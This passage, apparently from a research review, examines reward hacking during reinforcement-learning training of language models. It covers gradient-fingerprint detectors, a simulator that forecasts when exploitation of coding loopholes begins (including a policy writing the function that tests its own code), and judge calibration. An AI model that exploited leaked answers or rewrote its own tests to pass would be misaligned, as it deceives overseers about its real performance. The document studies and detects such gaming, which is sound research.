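A gap near zero means the policy would write much the same response without seeing the rubric, so it has learned the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. This is a useful but coarse stopping rule, because 100 steps is half the distance to the HealthBench peak, and a peak can be recognised only after the measure has passed it.

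The measure also can't detect faults in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so an alarm based on it would not have gone off. Yet judges comparing responses without a rubric preferred the starting model. They found the trained policy more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Grading responses directly is more expensive. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost twenty times as much per token as the training judge, and it scored the policy's responses every 20 steps. In the science run, the gold score peaked near step 200 and fell 22 points by step 600. If it fell steadily, it was 5 points below its peak by about step 290, so checks every 20 steps would probably have caught the problem by about step 300, well before the run ended.

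### Exploitation in mathematics and code

When a task has a checkable answer, researchers can label every response as honest or exploitative and measure a detector's accuracy directly. Experiments on such tasks don't involve style, so they are only indirect evidence about flattery, formatting or pet words.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied policies that write plausible reasoning but take the answer from elsewhere. In their mathematics runs, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. To test whether a response had used this number, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the answer changed.

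The detector computes how the model's weights would change if the model were trained on a given response, and compresses this change into a list of 1,024 numbers called the gradient fingerprint. A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups, and a strong language model reads 16 responses from each group to identify which group contains the responses that exploit the flaw. A detector's F1 score is high only if it finds most cases and produces few false positives. The table gives F1 scores for the fingerprints and for the same clustering applied to other data.

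| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Internal states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The fingerprints worked best early, while exploitation was still spreading. By step 20, 92% of responses exploited the flaw, and the method failed because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. A developer who first ran it late in training could be badly misled. The algorithm also produces two groups when nothing is wrong, so whether it raises an alarm depends on the model that reads the samples.

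The fingerprints come from the current checkpoint each time. This helps because a detector fitted once to a model's internal states can get worse as training changes those states. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), one such detector's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during GRPO, but only to 0.792 when it was refitted at each checkpoint. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that retraining the detector recovered most of a similar loss after fine-tuning.

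In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast the onset of exploitation before training starts. They collected 325 runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. One of them is a prompt that lets the policy write the function that tests its own code. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole, which is later than in CHERRL. At the growth rate of the HealthBench phrase, going from 20% to 50% of responses would take about 14 steps.

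Their simulator assigns each problem three probabilities, for a correct, an exploitative and any other response. The researchers fitted it to ten real runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to estimate how a reward for one kind of response on one problem changes the probabilities on all the other problems. They then used it to predict when exploitation would start in a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. One of the eight errors was exactly zero, probably because that plan never reached the 50% threshold in either the simulations or the real runs. Without that plan, the average error is about 13%.

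Repeated runs of the same plan varied considerably. When the researchers used five real runs to predict the typical onset in five others, the error averaged 23.5%. With that much variation, the difference between steps 68 and 91 in CHERRL would be meaningless, though the difference between 68 and 460 would not.

The forecasts also showed that how often the starting model exploits a loophole doesn't determine when exploitation takes over. Sampling more responses per problem or putting easy problems first made the onset earlier. Four orderings that the researchers chose using the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. A similar forecast for flattery would require runs in which someone had labelled the flattering responses, and nobody has published one.

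*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes a contrasting run, in which a learned reward stayed reliable. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using as the reward an AI judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. The judge had no access to the answer key, but the researchers compared its estimates with the key for all 25,600 responses over 100 steps. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to fool the judge. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when training used the answer key.

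Most style studies lack a direct test of this kind. With 256 responses per step, averaged over ten steps, the test would detect a change in the gap of roughly 2 to 5 points, depending on how similar the judge's errors are on the same problem.

An alarm on response length would have given a false alarm in this run. Responses to the test problems grew from 837 tokens to 1,056, but they grew almost as much, to 1,049, when the policy trained on the answer key, which can't reward padding.

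A hundred steps is a short run, and self-praise in CHERRL took hold only after step 450. The judge was also less reliable on harder problems. In a second run, of 50 steps on problems the starting model mostly failed, the judge's average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10% during training, so the policy doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence. The researchers had calibrated the judge on problems of mixed difficulty, and they suggest recalibrating it with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.
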